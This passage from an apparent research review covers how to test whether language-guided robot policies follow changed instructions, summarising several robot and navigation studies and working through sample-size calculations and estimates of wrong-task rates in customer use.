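The CAST paper also reports tests on a robot arm, with six tasks and ten trials each. When the table held only the objects for the task, the two policies performed about equally (35 and 32 successes out of 60). With other objects present, the standard policy succeeded only 19 times. The paper gives the CAST policy's total in this condition as 35, but the results for the six tasks add up to 32. With either total, the policies differed clearly only when the scene did not reveal the task.

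In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) tried to make physical tests less laborious. Five people each arranged the furniture in a mock studio apartment and wrote an instruction with two stops. The researchers then made four variants of each case, each with one small change: they reworded the instruction, changed its final goal, moved an object that did not affect the route, or moved one that did. Running all 25 cases three times gave 75 trials.

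Setting up a new arrangement meant moving furniture 8.8 metres in total, while all four variations together took about one metre. Changing the instruction requires no moving, so the most direct test of instruction following is also among the easiest to set up.

The robot scored above average when the final goal changed and below average when the researchers only reworded the instruction. Its score on one instruction fell from 100% to 33% after rewording, with three runs of each wording. The higher score for changed goals is weaker evidence than it seems, because the robot earns half the marks for reaching the first stop, which stayed the same. It could therefore ignore the new goal and still score 50%. Counting only arrivals at the new goal would avoid this.

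Anwar and colleagues reversed the direction in the instruction given to a simulated block-pushing arm. Performance fell, and the arm pushed a block to the right after the instruction had changed to "left".

NavTrust, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, includes a small physical test in a robotics laboratory. It compares Uni-NaVid with ETPNav, an agent that plans on a map it builds as it moves. With the unaltered instruction, both reached the goal in 25 steps. When the testers masked words, Uni-NaVid took 41 steps and ETPNav failed. When they rewrote the instruction in a professional style, Uni-NaVid took 55 steps and ETPNav failed again. When a language model first simplified the rewritten instruction, Uni-NaVid took 33 steps and ETPNav reached the goal in 49.

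The paper reports one result per condition, without the number of repeats. The goal also never changed, so Uni-NaVid's success with masked words does not show that it would go somewhere else if asked.

A compromise is to test models on real photographs without a robot. *NaviTrace* (Windecker, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave vision-language models an instruction and an image from one of 1,000 real scenarios and had them draw the path to take. This tests whether a model can plan a route that matches the instruction, but a robot's movements could still depend on something other than the instruction.

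### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose one policy follows new instructions 30% of the time and another 50%. The number of trials each policy needs, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level (two-sided), is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

Here p is 0.3, q is 0.5 and m is their average, 0.4. The result is (1.358 + 0.571)² / 0.04, or about 93 trials per policy.

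The next table shows, for the number of trials in each study, how high the second policy's rate would have to be for the test to have the same 80% chance of distinguishing it from a rate of 30%. The formula is only approximate for the smallest numbers of trials.

| Comparison | Trials per condition | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Glossop and colleagues, one navigation instruction | 5 | Not even 100% is enough |
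| Fang and colleagues, one instruction | 10 | 88% |
| Anwar and colleagues, one kind of change | 15 | 79% |
| PolaRiS, one physical scene | 20 | 73% |
| Glossop and colleagues, arm with other objects present | 60 | 55% |
| Fang and colleagues, all unfamiliar instructions | 120 | 48% |
| Glossop and colleagues, all navigation instructions | 135 | 47% |

Only the pooled totals in the last two rows exceed 93 trials. Results for single instructions, such as the pillar or the apple, can suggest where a policy goes wrong but can establish only very large differences. The label-cleaning experiments by Holk and colleagues came close to 93, with 80 trials per policy on tabletop tasks, but they used ordinary instructions.

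Pooled trials give a less precise estimate than their number suggests, because repeated trials of one instruction tend to turn out alike. In the trials by Fang and colleagues, the unguided arm went for the right target between 2 and 10 times out of 10, depending on the instruction. The variance between instructions was about three times what chance alone would produce. For estimating how often this arm follows a new instruction, the 120 trials are therefore equivalent to only about 41 independent ones, and the 95% interval around 68% runs from roughly 51% to 84%.

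The comparison with guidance is less affected because both versions received the same instructions. The rate rose for nine of the twelve instructions and fell for two. For a fixed number of trials, a tester gets a better general estimate from trying 60 instructions twice each than from trying 12 ten times each.

### Robots in customers' hands

In all of these trials, researchers chose the instruction and watched the robot. Some trials took place in a public park or in scenes that evaluators arranged freely, but none involved a customer using a robot for their own purposes. The trials therefore can't be used to estimate how often robots do the wrong task when customers use them.

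Such a rate cannot be calculated from laboratory results alone, because it depends on how often customers ask for something that conflicts with the robot's habit. If the robot makes no such errors on other requests, then:

share of requests that lead to the wrong task = share that conflict with the habit × share of those the robot gets wrong

The unguided arm went for a wrong target in 37 of the 120 unfamiliar trials, or 31%. At that rate, it would attempt the wrong task in about 1.5% of all requests if 5% of a customer's requests conflicted with its habits, and in about 15% if half did. The laboratory trials don't show which share is closer to actual use, and the 31% might not hold for a different robot with different training. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every task a user may need, so the share of conflicting requests is unlikely to be zero.

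A developer's records could supply the missing number, but only if they included the total number of requests and, for each one, its wording, what else the robot could have done in that scene, and which object or place it went for. A log entry such as "failed to deliver the cup" does not show whether the cup slipped or the robot fetched something else. Customers may also put the right object in place themselves and report nothing.

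The total number of requests matters less than the number in which the instruction and the proxy call for different tasks. If a robot handled 300 of these and never attempted the wrong task, we could be 95% confident that its true error rate on such requests was below 1%. Even a million requests for the usual chore in the usual kitchen would not support that conclusion.
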